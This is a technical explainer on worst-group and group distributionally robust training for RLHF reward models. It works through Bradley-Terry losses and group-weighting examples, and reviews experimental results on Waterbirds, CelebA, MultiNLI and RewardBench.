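# Worst-group and distributionally robust training of reward models

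## Reward models, groups and the worst-group objective

A reward model is a language model adapted to output a single number that scores how good a response is to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit the reward model to human judgements, then use its scores to train a second language model, the one that people talk to. Ordinary training minimizes the reward model's average error over these judgements. Worst-group and distributionally robust training instead try to minimize the error on whichever part of the data has the largest error, such as the judgements of a minority of annotators or the questions on one subject.

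### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is the preference pair, a prompt with two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as chosen and the other as rejected. No annotator supplies a score. The scores have to come out of the comparisons, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard way of getting them from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests between two items. Bradley-Terry gives every item a positive strength and sets the probability that item i beats item j to i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as e^r, where r is an unrestricted score, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

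P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Here m is the reward margin, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88, and a margin of −2 gives 0.12. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the margins unchanged, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

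Maximum likelihood then yields the training loss for a single pair:

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

The loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2. Far below zero it grows almost in proportion to the size of the margin, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The language model needs only a small change in code, a linear layer that maps its internal state at the last token of the response to one number. Average-loss training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the mean of this loss over all pairs.

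Engineers use the reward model's scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward given at the end of each response, and training raises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Both methods favour responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

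### An average of 88% and a group at 40%

We can test a reward model on pairs held out from training by counting how often the chosen response gets the higher score. Average accuracy is that share over all held-out pairs. Suppose the pairs fall into two groups of unequal size:

| Group | Held-out pairs | Ranked correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 8,370 | 93.0% |
| B | 1,000 | 400 | 40.0% |
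| All | 10,000 | 8,770 | 87.7% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group, here 40%, which is worse than chance. On prompts like those in group B, a best-of-two system built on this model would return the annotators' less preferred response more than half the time. The average accuracy of 87.7% doesn't show this.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) gives results with a similar pattern for a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs in four categories. The model's mean score is 61.1%, but it scores 89.1% on ordinary chat, 68.6% on reasoning, 45.7% on safety and 41.0% on harder chat prompts. These results call for some caution because the model appears to be a policy (a language model that writes responses) trained directly on preferences, not a separate reward model, and because the mean weights the four categories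 equally regardless of size.

The researcher decides what counts as a group. Grouping by annotator puts together pairs judged by people of the same country, age band or political leaning. Grouping by prompt domain separates, for example, mathematics, medical advice and requests for harmful information. Grouping by response attribute sorts pairs by how the two responses differ, such as whether the chosen one is longer or shorter.

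Small groups do badly under average-loss training because the mean weights each group's loss by its share of the data. Suppose a minority group has a tenth of the pairs and the majority has the rest. A change that lowers the majority's loss and raises the minority's will still reduce the mean if the minority's loss rises by less than nine times as much as the majority's falls. *PAFO* (2026), which concerns reward models for individual users, therefore treats a model trained on the mixed data as a model of the majority and fine-tunes a further copy for each minority group. The methods that follow keep a single model and change the objective.

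### The worst mixture is a single group

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) starts from the thought that the data a model will meet may not be distributed like the data it was trained on. We write down a set of distributions that we regard as possible, the ambiguity set, and minimize the highest expected loss over that set:

minimize over θ: the largest value, over all Q in the ambiguity set, of the expected loss under Q

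where θ stands for the model's parameters. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, trace the approach to work by Scarf in 1958.

The effect of DRO depends on the ambiguity set. If the set contains only the training distribution, DRO is average-loss training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warn in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that a very broad set makes the model too pessimistic to be useful, because training then optimizes for implausible distributions. They instead build the set from prior knowledge of how the data divide into groups. Let P(1), ..., P(m) be the distributions of pairs within m groups, and let the ambiguity set contain every mixture q(1)P(1) + ... + q(m)P(m) in which the weights q are non-negative and sum to one. DRO with this set is called group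 DRO.

The inner maximum now has a simple solution. Let L(g) be the expected loss on group g. The expected loss under a mixture is the weighted average q(1)L(1) + ... + q(m)L(m), and a weighted average can never exceed its largest term. It equals that term when all the weight sits on the group with the highest loss. So the worst mixture is always a single group (or a tie between several), and the objective reduces to

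minimize over θ: max over g of L(g)

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) write this objective with the Bradley-Terry loss as L, then extend it to policies trained directly on preferences.

Group DRO therefore allows very large shifts in the proportions of the groups, up to data drawn entirely from group B, but no other kind of shift. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that it still assumes each group's training examples represent that group faithfully, which may well be false for a group with few examples. Other ambiguity sets need no groups and include every distribution within some distance of the training data.

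### The game between model and weights

Taking the maximum literally makes for awkward training. An earlier algorithm for group DRO picked out the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They keep the weights instead and treat the problem as a game:

minimize over θ, maximize over q: q(1)L(1) + ... + q(m)L(m)

One player, the model, lowers the weighted loss. The other, usually called the adversary, is nothing more than a rule for shifting weight towards groups with high loss. The online algorithm alternates between them, starting from equal weights:

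1. Draw a group at random, each with the same probability, then draw a pair from that group and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters, with the pair's gradient multiplied by the group's new weight.

Ramesh and colleagues instead draw groups in proportion to their size, and compensate by dividing the sampled loss and its gradient by the group's share of the data. The bookkeeping adds little to the run time, which Sagawa and colleagues measured to be within 5% of ordinary training.

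A crude example of the algorithm uses a reward model whose only feature is length. The model gives the longer response in each pair a score of θ and the shorter one a score of zero. Annotators always chose the longer response in group A, which is 90% of the data, and the shorter one in group B, which is the other 10%. The pairs in B are bias-conflicting, meaning that the chosen response lacks the surface feature that chosen responses usually have. The margin is therefore θ for every pair in A and −θ for every pair in B.

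Average-loss training sets σ(θ) to 0.9, the share of pairs in which the longer response won, so θ = log 9 ≈ 2.197. The loss is 0.105 on A and 2.303 on B. Group DRO starts from this θ, with a weight of one half on each group, η = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1 for the model. Every update uses the exact loss of both groups, so the results don't depend on chance.

In the first update, A's weight becomes 0.5 × e^(0.5 × 0.105) = 0.527 and B's becomes 0.5 × e^(0.5 × 2.303) = 1.581. Dividing by their sum, 2.108, gives 0.25 and 0.75. The slope of the loss with respect to θ is σ(θ) − 1 = −0.1 for A and σ(θ) = 0.9 for B, so the weighted slope is 0.25 × (−0.1) + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.65, and θ falls from 2.197 to 1.547. Two more rounds of the same arithmetic complete the table:

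| Update | Loss on A | Loss on B | New weight of A | New weight of B | New θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 1.547 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 1.740 | 0.133 | 0.867 | 0.856 |
| 3 | 0.354 | 1.210 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.245 |

At the final θ, the loss is 0.578 on A and 0.823 on B. The worst-group loss has dropped by almost two thirds, while the mean loss over all pairs has risen from 0.325 to 0.603. B's weight kept growing while its loss fell, because the weights depend on the sum of all past losses and so lag behind the current losses. A fourth update moves θ past zero to −0.23. A then has the higher loss, and its weight starts to rise again.

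The solution of the game is θ = 0, where both groups have a loss of 0.693. Whether this is a good outcome depends on what the groups are. If length is a superficial habit of the annotators, the model should ignore it, and in a realistic reward model other features would then decide each pair. If A and B are two populations that really want different things, θ = 0 produces a tie on every pair and serves neither. For this reason, Ramesh and colleagues add a description of the group to the prompt, so the model can score the same response differently for different people. They also concede that the worst-case objective may be overly conservative and lower average performance. Zhang and colleagues propose minimizing the average of the k largest group losses instead, to keep a single outlier group with a very high loss from dominating the objective.

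### How fast it converges, and for which models

Sagawa and colleagues prove a guarantee for the algorithm under strong conditions. The loss must be convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys in which to get stuck), the loss and its gradient must be bounded, and the parameters must lie in a bounded convex set. Define the error as the gap between the worst-group loss reached and the lowest worst-group loss attainable. After T updates with m groups, the expected error is at most

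2m × √(10 (B²G² + C² log m) / T)

where B bounds the size of the parameters, G the gradient and C the loss. The guarantee applies to the average of the parameters over all updates, not to their final value, which makes sense given how θ overshot in the example.

The error shrinks as 1/√T, as in ordinary stochastic gradient descent, so halving it takes four times as many updates. The number of groups, m, matters more. Under this bound, reducing the error to ε takes on the order of m² log m / ε² samples. Zhang and colleagues improve this to m log m / ε², and cite a proof that no algorithm can do better than m / ε². They attribute the looser bound to noisy gradients, since each update uses only one of the m groups. Their simplest method instead draws one example from every group at each step. Constants aside, going from two groups to twenty multiplies the samples required by about 430 under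 the looser bound and by about 43 under the tighter one. This is a reason to be careful about dividing annotators into dozens of demographic groups, though these are worst-case bounds and fewer samples may be enough in practice.

Neither convergence proof covers ordinary reward-model training, which updates the whole network, because the loss is then not convex in the parameters. The problem is convex if an engineer freezes the language model and trains only the final linear layer, since the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the margin and the margin is then a linear function of the parameters. Ramesh and colleagues use the same restriction for policies to show that the game has an equilibrium.

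Sagawa and colleagues report that the algorithm was well behaved on their neural classifiers, which the theory does not cover, although group DRO brought little or no gain when those classifiers were free to fit every training example. The group weights can also collapse onto a subset of groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies group weights to the training of a policy on mathematics problems. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy solved 33.9% of problems in the worst group at the first attempt. Group weights raised this to 37.7%, but they collapsed onto about 12 groups. A version that corrects the weights with a running average kept about 24 groups active and reached 39.6%. The paper describes this as a toy study, and it involved no reward model learned from preferences, so it is weak evidence about reward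 models. It does suggest monitoring the weights as well as the losses.

### Why not simply upweight the small groups?

A remedy that needs less compute is to weight each group by the inverse of its size, once, before training starts. In the length example, this puts equal weight on A and B and also gives θ = 0, but only because the two groups are symmetric. Inverse-size weights correct for how common a group is, but not for how hard it is to fit.

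If annotators in group B instead choose the shorter response in only 60% of pairs, the longer response wins 70% of the time under equal weights. Training then sets σ(θ) to 0.7, and the loss is 0.357 on A and 0.865 on B. Group DRO still arrives at θ = 0, with a loss of 0.693 on both groups. Fixed weights of one sixth on A and five sixths on B would give the same result, but we could not have found those weights from the group sizes.

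Sagawa and colleagues show that this holds generally in the convex case: some fixed weighting always has the group DRO solution among its minimizers, but finding that weighting requires solving the robust problem first. Without convexity, there may be no such weighting. Their counterexample has two data points and a loss curve with several local minima. The robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. Neural reward models are not convex, so the difference between adaptive and fixed weights could matter for them, though only experiments can show how much.

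### Loss is what training lowers, accuracy is what people report

Group DRO minimizes the worst-group loss, but papers mostly report worst-group accuracy. Jo and colleagues interpret worst-group accuracy as accuracy under the most extreme mixture of groups, with all the mass on the worst-performing group. Overall accuracy therefore cannot fall below worst-group accuracy when the group proportions change, as long as the distribution of pairs within each group stays the same.

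Every wrongly ranked pair has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.693, so a group's error rate cannot exceed its mean loss divided by 0.693. A worst-group loss of 0.2 therefore guarantees at least 71% accuracy in every group, but at a loss of 0.693 or more the bound guarantees nothing. In the worked example, B's loss stayed above that level, falling from 2.303 to 0.823 over three updates. Its accuracy remained at 0% because θ was still positive, so every pair in B was still ranked wrongly.

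The group with the highest mean loss can even differ from the group with the lowest accuracy. Suppose every pair in one group has a margin of 0.1. The model ranks all of them correctly, but the mean loss is 0.644 because the margins are so small. In a second group, nine pairs out of ten have a margin of 4 and the tenth has a margin of −4, so accuracy is 90% and the mean loss is 0.418. Group DRO would shift weight to the first group because its loss is higher, even though the model makes mistakes only in the second.

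## Group DRO on birds, faces and sentence pairs: why regularization was needed

A low worst-group loss on the training data is useful only if it carries over to new data. Sagawa and colleagues applied group DRO to two image classifiers and a text classifier, and found that in large neural networks it may not carry over. The advice to regularize group DRO strongly comes from these experiments, though none of them used a reward model. A classifier labels a single input, and the text task kept only examples with an agreed label, whereas annotators comparing two responses for a reward model often disagree about which is better.

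### Three datasets with a misleading shortcut

Each dataset has a label to predict and a spurious attribute, a feature that correlates with the label but doesn't determine it. Each combination of label and attribute value is a group, so two labels and two attribute values give four groups.

Sagawa and colleagues made the first dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the attribute is a water or land background. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a model could classify 95% of the images correctly from the background alone. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

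In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the model predicts whether a person's hair is blond or dark, and the attribute is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the model predicts whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", because these words are much more common in the contradictions that crowdworkers wrote. The three labels and two attribute values give six groups. The smallest group, in which the second sentence contains one of these words and follows from the first, has 1,521 of 206,175 training examples.

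Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned the image network ResNet50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. The training algorithm uses the group labels, but the model never receives them as input.

### Both objectives fit every group

With the usual settings, Sagawa and colleagues trained models for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. The models trained to minimize average loss correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. Their average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, but their worst-group test accuracy was only 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%.

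Group DRO also fitted nearly all the training data. On CelebA its worst-group test accuracy was again 41.1%, with an average of 94.7%. On MultiNLI it reached 66.4%, with an average of 82.0%. On Waterbirds, however, worst-group accuracy rose 17 points to 76.9%, while the average stayed at 97.4%. Sagawa and colleagues count all three datasets as failures and don't explain this gain. The group weights may matter early in training, when losses are still large, and those early updates may affect which of many zero-loss solutions the network reaches.

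The failure follows from the objective, because a model with zero loss on every training example minimizes both the average loss and the worst-group loss. For a classifier with two labels, the loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, with the margin m now measuring how strongly the model favours the correct label. At a margin of 10, the loss is 0.000045 and its slope is about the same size. With the step size η = 0.5 from the length example, one update multiplies a group's weight by 1.00002, and the weights multiply gradients that are close to zero.

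The test loss can still differ greatly between groups. Let δ(g) be the generalization gap of group g, its test loss minus its training loss. Then

worst-group test loss = max over g of [L(g) + δ(g)]

where L(g) is now the loss on the group's training examples. If every L(g) is zero, only the largest gap remains, and group DRO does nothing to reduce it. A large network can memorize 56 waterbirds on land one by one and rely on the background for everything else.

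### Why weights fade once a model separates the data

Fixed weights have the same problem. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports experiments across several architectures, tasks and datasets, with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after enough epochs the results for most ratios were indistinguishable from unweighted training. An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

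*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains the fading through margins and the kind of solution gradient descent tends to reach. We can see the basic idea in a linear model that already classifies every training example correctly. Multiplying all its parameters by a factor multiplies every margin by the same factor, so the loss keeps falling as the parameters grow. Suppose one example has a margin of c and a weight of 1, and another has a margin of 2c and a weight of 256. When margins are large, the loss is close to e^(−margin), so the weighted losses are about e^(−c) and 256 × e^(−2c).

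At c = 2, the second example contributes about 35 times as much loss as the first. The two contributions are equal at c = log 256 ≈ 5.5, and by c = 10 the first contributes 86 times as much as the second. A weight of w is equivalent to subtracting log w from the margin. This amount is fixed while the margins grow without limit, so the examples with the smallest margins eventually dominate the gradient whatever their weights. In the limit, weighted and unweighted training both favour the direction that maximizes the smallest margin.

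Group DRO changes its weights during training, so an argument about fixed weights doesn't fully cover it. Xu and colleagues extend their analysis to weights that are themselves optimized. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) reaches the conclusion in its title for a broader class of methods. One of its proofs shows that gradient descent still drives the weighted loss to zero for linear classifiers trained with weights that vary but stay close to fixed positive values. Group DRO's weights probably come close to meeting this condition once all the losses are tiny, because each update then barely changes them.

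The same calculation shows why an L2 penalty can help. If the penalty holds c at 2, the margins stop growing and the weight of 256 keeps most of its influence. But how much the weights matter then depends on the strength of the penalty, and *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* leaves open how to choose that strength for a given set of weights.

### Strong penalties and short training

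Sagawa and colleagues raised the coefficient of the L2 penalty from its default of 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. In separate experiments they kept the default penalty and stopped early, after one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Dataset and regularization | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
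|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, strong L2 | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, strong L2 | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

The improvement in worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 37.8% to 86.7% compares average-loss training with group DRO under the same penalty, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding the penalty. Adding the penalty to average-loss training made worst-group accuracy slightly worse on CelebA (from 41.1% to 37.8%) and much worse on Waterbirds (from 60.0% to 21.3%). Adding it to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 41.1% to 86.7% and lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points. So on CelebA, neither the penalty nor group DRO helped the worst group on its own.

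The training accuracies show why regularization was needed. Without the strong penalty, average-loss training on CelebA had a worst-group accuracy of 99.9% on the training data and 41.1% on the test data. With it, the figures were 40.4% and 37.8%. The penalty almost closed the gap between training and test accuracy, but the model could no longer fit all the training data, and minimizing the average loss left the worst group poorly fitted. Group DRO under the same penalty kept worst-group training accuracy at 93.4%, and most of that carried over to the test data.

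Stronger L2 penalties did not help BERT. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven coefficients between 0.01 and 10 on MultiNLI, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than with no penalty. BERT's default dropout hadn't prevented the failure at 20 epochs either. MultiNLI is the closest of the three tasks to reward modelling because it fine-tunes a language model, and early stopping is the only regularization shown to help there. But early stopping on this task meant training for three epochs, as BERT's developers recommend, so it was ordinary practice, and the failure appeared only after unusually long training.

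These experiments also had good validation data. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues built validation and test sets in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. They then computed average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set. They expect tuning to be harder and noisier when the validation set is as skewed as the training set, as it usually would be.

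Group DRO helped even when the groups were inexact. In another CelebA experiment with a strong L2 penalty, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses and smiling. Combined with hair colour, these attributes define 64 groups. Training with these groups gave 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when training with the original four and 37.8% for average-loss training.

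### Extra weight for groups that generalize badly

Even with a strong penalty, the gaps remained uneven. For group DRO on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses would therefore leave the smallest group with a higher test loss. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the unknown gap δ(g) with a rough estimate that depends on the number of training examples, n(g):

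minimize over θ: max over g of [L(g) + C / √n(g)]

The constant C represents the model's capacity and was chosen on validation data. On Waterbirds the best value was C = 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 examples and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,500. For the two adjusted losses to be equal, the smaller group's training loss must be about 0.23 lower. At C = 4 the adjustment was too large, and small groups did better while large ones did worse.

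This group adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting worst-group error by more than a third. However, it lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps were more even, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%, while average accuracy slipped from 93.5% to 93.4%. Sagawa and colleagues did not test the adjustment on MultiNLI.

The adjustment doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it has no gradient. It can only change the group weights, so it can't replace regularization when the losses have vanished. Under average-loss training it would have no effect, because it would add the same constant to the objective for every model. Jo and colleagues later used the same scaling to limit how far the distribution within each group can shift in their ambiguity set. The limit is ε / √n(g), measured in the network's internal representation,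 so smaller groups get more protection against unrepresentative samples.

### Fixed weights as a competitor

Sagawa and colleagues also tested upweighting by inverse group size, which they carried out by drawing every group equally often. They gave all methods a search over penalty strengths and stopping times, and selected by worst-group validation accuracy. The test results in per cent, with standard deviations for the worst group, were:

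| Dataset | ERM, average | Upweighting, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Upweighting, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 91.4 ± 1.1 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 ± 3.7 | 83.3 ± 2.8 | 88.9 ± 2.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 66.4 ± 1.6 | 64.8 ± 1.6 | 77.7 ± 1.4 |

On the image datasets, upweighting accounts for most of the improvement over average-loss training. Group DRO's remaining lead on Waterbirds may come from the group adjustment, which only group DRO could use. Without the adjustment, it reached 84.6% with the strong penalty and 86.0% with early stopping.

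The MultiNLI results are the best evidence for adaptive weights. Upweighting did worse than average-loss training on both measures. The worst-group difference of 1.6 points is too small to rule out chance, but group DRO's lead of almost 13 points over upweighting is large enough to rule it out. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasized the rarest group to the detriment of the others.

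Later comparisons on images make the gap look smaller. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports results for group DRO and for resampling, which changes how often training draws different kinds of example. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 78.6% with group DRO, 77.7% with resampling and 69.1% with average-loss training, while average accuracy was 88.8%, 89.4% and 84.1% respectively. On CelebA, in the same order, worst-group accuracy was 89.0%, 87.4% and 62.6%, and average accuracy was 91.4%, 92.0% and 95.1%. Resampling achieved at least nine tenths of group DRO's worst-group gain on both datasets. But group DRO's 78.6% on Waterbirds is 13 points below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported, so the training set-up can matter more than the choice between these methods. The comparison also does not cover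 tasks like MultiNLI, where upweighting did badly.

Equal group sizes may not be the right target. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the features of four groups as Gaussian distributions and calculates how the best linear classifier for each mix of groups would perform on balanced test data. Balanced training data gives a mean accuracy of 92.1% over the four groups. The top tenth of the mixes examined all exceed 91.8%, including some that are far from balanced. This suggests that a practitioner can often get close to the best result without finding exact weights. However, these accuracies are means over groups in an idealized model, so they don't show that the worst group does equally well.

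### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting, a method by Kirichenko and colleagues, is an alternative that takes less computation. We train a network in the ordinary way, then retrain only its last layer on a smaller set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The assumption is that the network has already learned to recognize the relevant feature, such as the shape of a bird, but its last layer gives too much weight to the background. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained results similar to group DRO's with a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data. They recommend taking this set from data that the network hasn't seen.

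Delzer and Bender tested both methods with very little data. Apart from Follicles, a medical dataset they used as it was, each of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training images in each minority group. In the symmetric versions, a shortcut such as background brightness or a watermark matched the label in 98% of both classes. In the asymmetric versions it was skewed in only one class. They applied both methods to image classifiers that had already learned the shortcut. Average group accuracy below is the plain mean of the four group accuracies, in per cent:

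| Dataset | Average group: before | Last layer | Group DRO | Worst group: before | Last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
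| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that group DRO generally gave stronger corrections than last-layer retraining. It had higher worst-group accuracy on seven of the nine datasets, but higher average group accuracy on only five. It was also much slower, often needing several hundred epochs when last-layer retraining needed a few.

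Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage in this comparison. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender drew the balanced set from images the network had already trained on. The set had 32 images for every dataset except Follicles. In most cases the network classified all 32 correctly before retraining began, so the loss was almost zero and the last layer hardly changed. On Follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the starting accuracy was 81.6%, last-layer retraining beat group DRO on both measures. Delzer and Bender suspect that a low starting loss also limited group DRO, since they applied it to networks that were already trained. Sagawa and colleagues had the same vanishing-loss problem on CelebA.

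Delzer and Bender also repeated some of the runs with group labels inferred from the network's behaviour. On asymmetric Camelyon17, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 75.6% to 38.6%, below the uncorrected network's. On symmetric Smiling, it rose from 4.8% to 40.8%, even though only a fifth of the labels in one minority group were correct. Worse labels should not improve the method, and they attribute the gain to the way they had to select models. Each minority group had only two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

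## Reward models trained for a single epoch

Group DRO failed on classifiers that had fitted almost every training example, after 20 to 300 passes through the data. Developers often train reward models for only one pass. A model trained on each preference pair only once can't have memorized the pair before its loss is computed, so the group losses might stay informative throughout training. This depends on how quickly reward models overfit and on whether each pair appears only once in an epoch.

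### What happens after the first epoch

Stopping after one epoch goes back at least to InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The InstructGPT reward model learned from rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) reports that the InstructGPT team found the reward model's test loss could rise after the first epoch.

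*Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere's technical report on a 111-billion-parameter language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in reward-model performance on a second epoch over the same data. Cohere attributes the collapse to memorization but gives no figures. It instead trained its reward model in two stages, with one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality pairs followed by training on about 350,000 higher-quality ones.

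In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for five epochs on each of three datasets, which had between 18,000 and 100,000 training pairs. They report no significant fall in held-out accuracy, again without giving figures. For the reward models they used in reinforcement learning, they instead stopped training when held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs.

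The most detailed numbers come from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark with six domains. Most of its questions ask the reward model to pick one good response out of four, so chance is 25%. They trained models for one, two and three epochs on two preference datasets, Tulu (270,000 pairs) and Skywork (80,000). The table gives the average over the six domains and the lowest domain score, in per cent:

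| Base model and data | Learning rate | Average, 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs | Lowest domain, 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 | 41.2 | 31.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 | 37.5 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 | 35.6 | 35.8 | 31.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 | 41.9 | 37.5 | 40.0 |
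| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 32.5 |

A second epoch raised the average score in four of the five configurations, but in three of those four it reduced the lowest domain score. I put little weight on any single drop, because the lowest domain is nearly always precise instruction following, which has only 160 prompts and therefore a standard error of about 4 points. The averages are noisy too, since two one-epoch runs with the same base model, data and learning rate scored 60.0 and 59.1.

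Larger changes appear within single models. Between one epoch and two, the Qwen model's average rose by 0.3 points, but its safety score fell from 88.0% to 78.4% and its score on Focus, which tests for on-topic answers, rose from 63.2% to 76.0%. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when each group starts to overfit. The column headings in the epoch comparison don't match those in the main results for the same models, and the domain names here follow the main results.

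Overfitting did less damage to policies than to benchmark scores. At the highest learning rate, the reward model trained for three epochs had a benchmark score 5.8 points lower than the one trained for a single epoch. Policies trained by reinforcement learning averaged 60.2 on nine tasks with the three-epoch model and 60.7 with the single-epoch model. The gap was larger for best-of-16 sampling, which averaged 48.0 with the three-epoch model and 51.5 with the single-epoch model.

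### Why the reports may disagree

The learning rate explains part of the disagreement. At the highest rate that Malik and colleagues tried, each extra epoch lowered the score by about 3 points, while at the two lower rates a second epoch helped. Cohere's peak rate in its first stage was twice that highest rate, although its batches of 1,024 make the rates hard to compare. Model size may also matter, because larger models may memorize more easily. Cohere trained its reward models from checkpoints of Command A, which is more than ten times as large as the models in the table.

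The reports also use different metrics, since the InstructGPT finding concerns test loss and that of Singhal and colleagues concerns accuracy. Suppose 70% of held-out pairs have a margin of 1 and the rest have a margin of −1. Accuracy is 70% and the mean loss is 0.61. If further training multiplies every margin by four, accuracy stays at 70% but the loss doubles to 1.22. A reward model can therefore overfit in loss while its accuracy hardly changes. Loss matters more for group DRO because the group weights depend on it.

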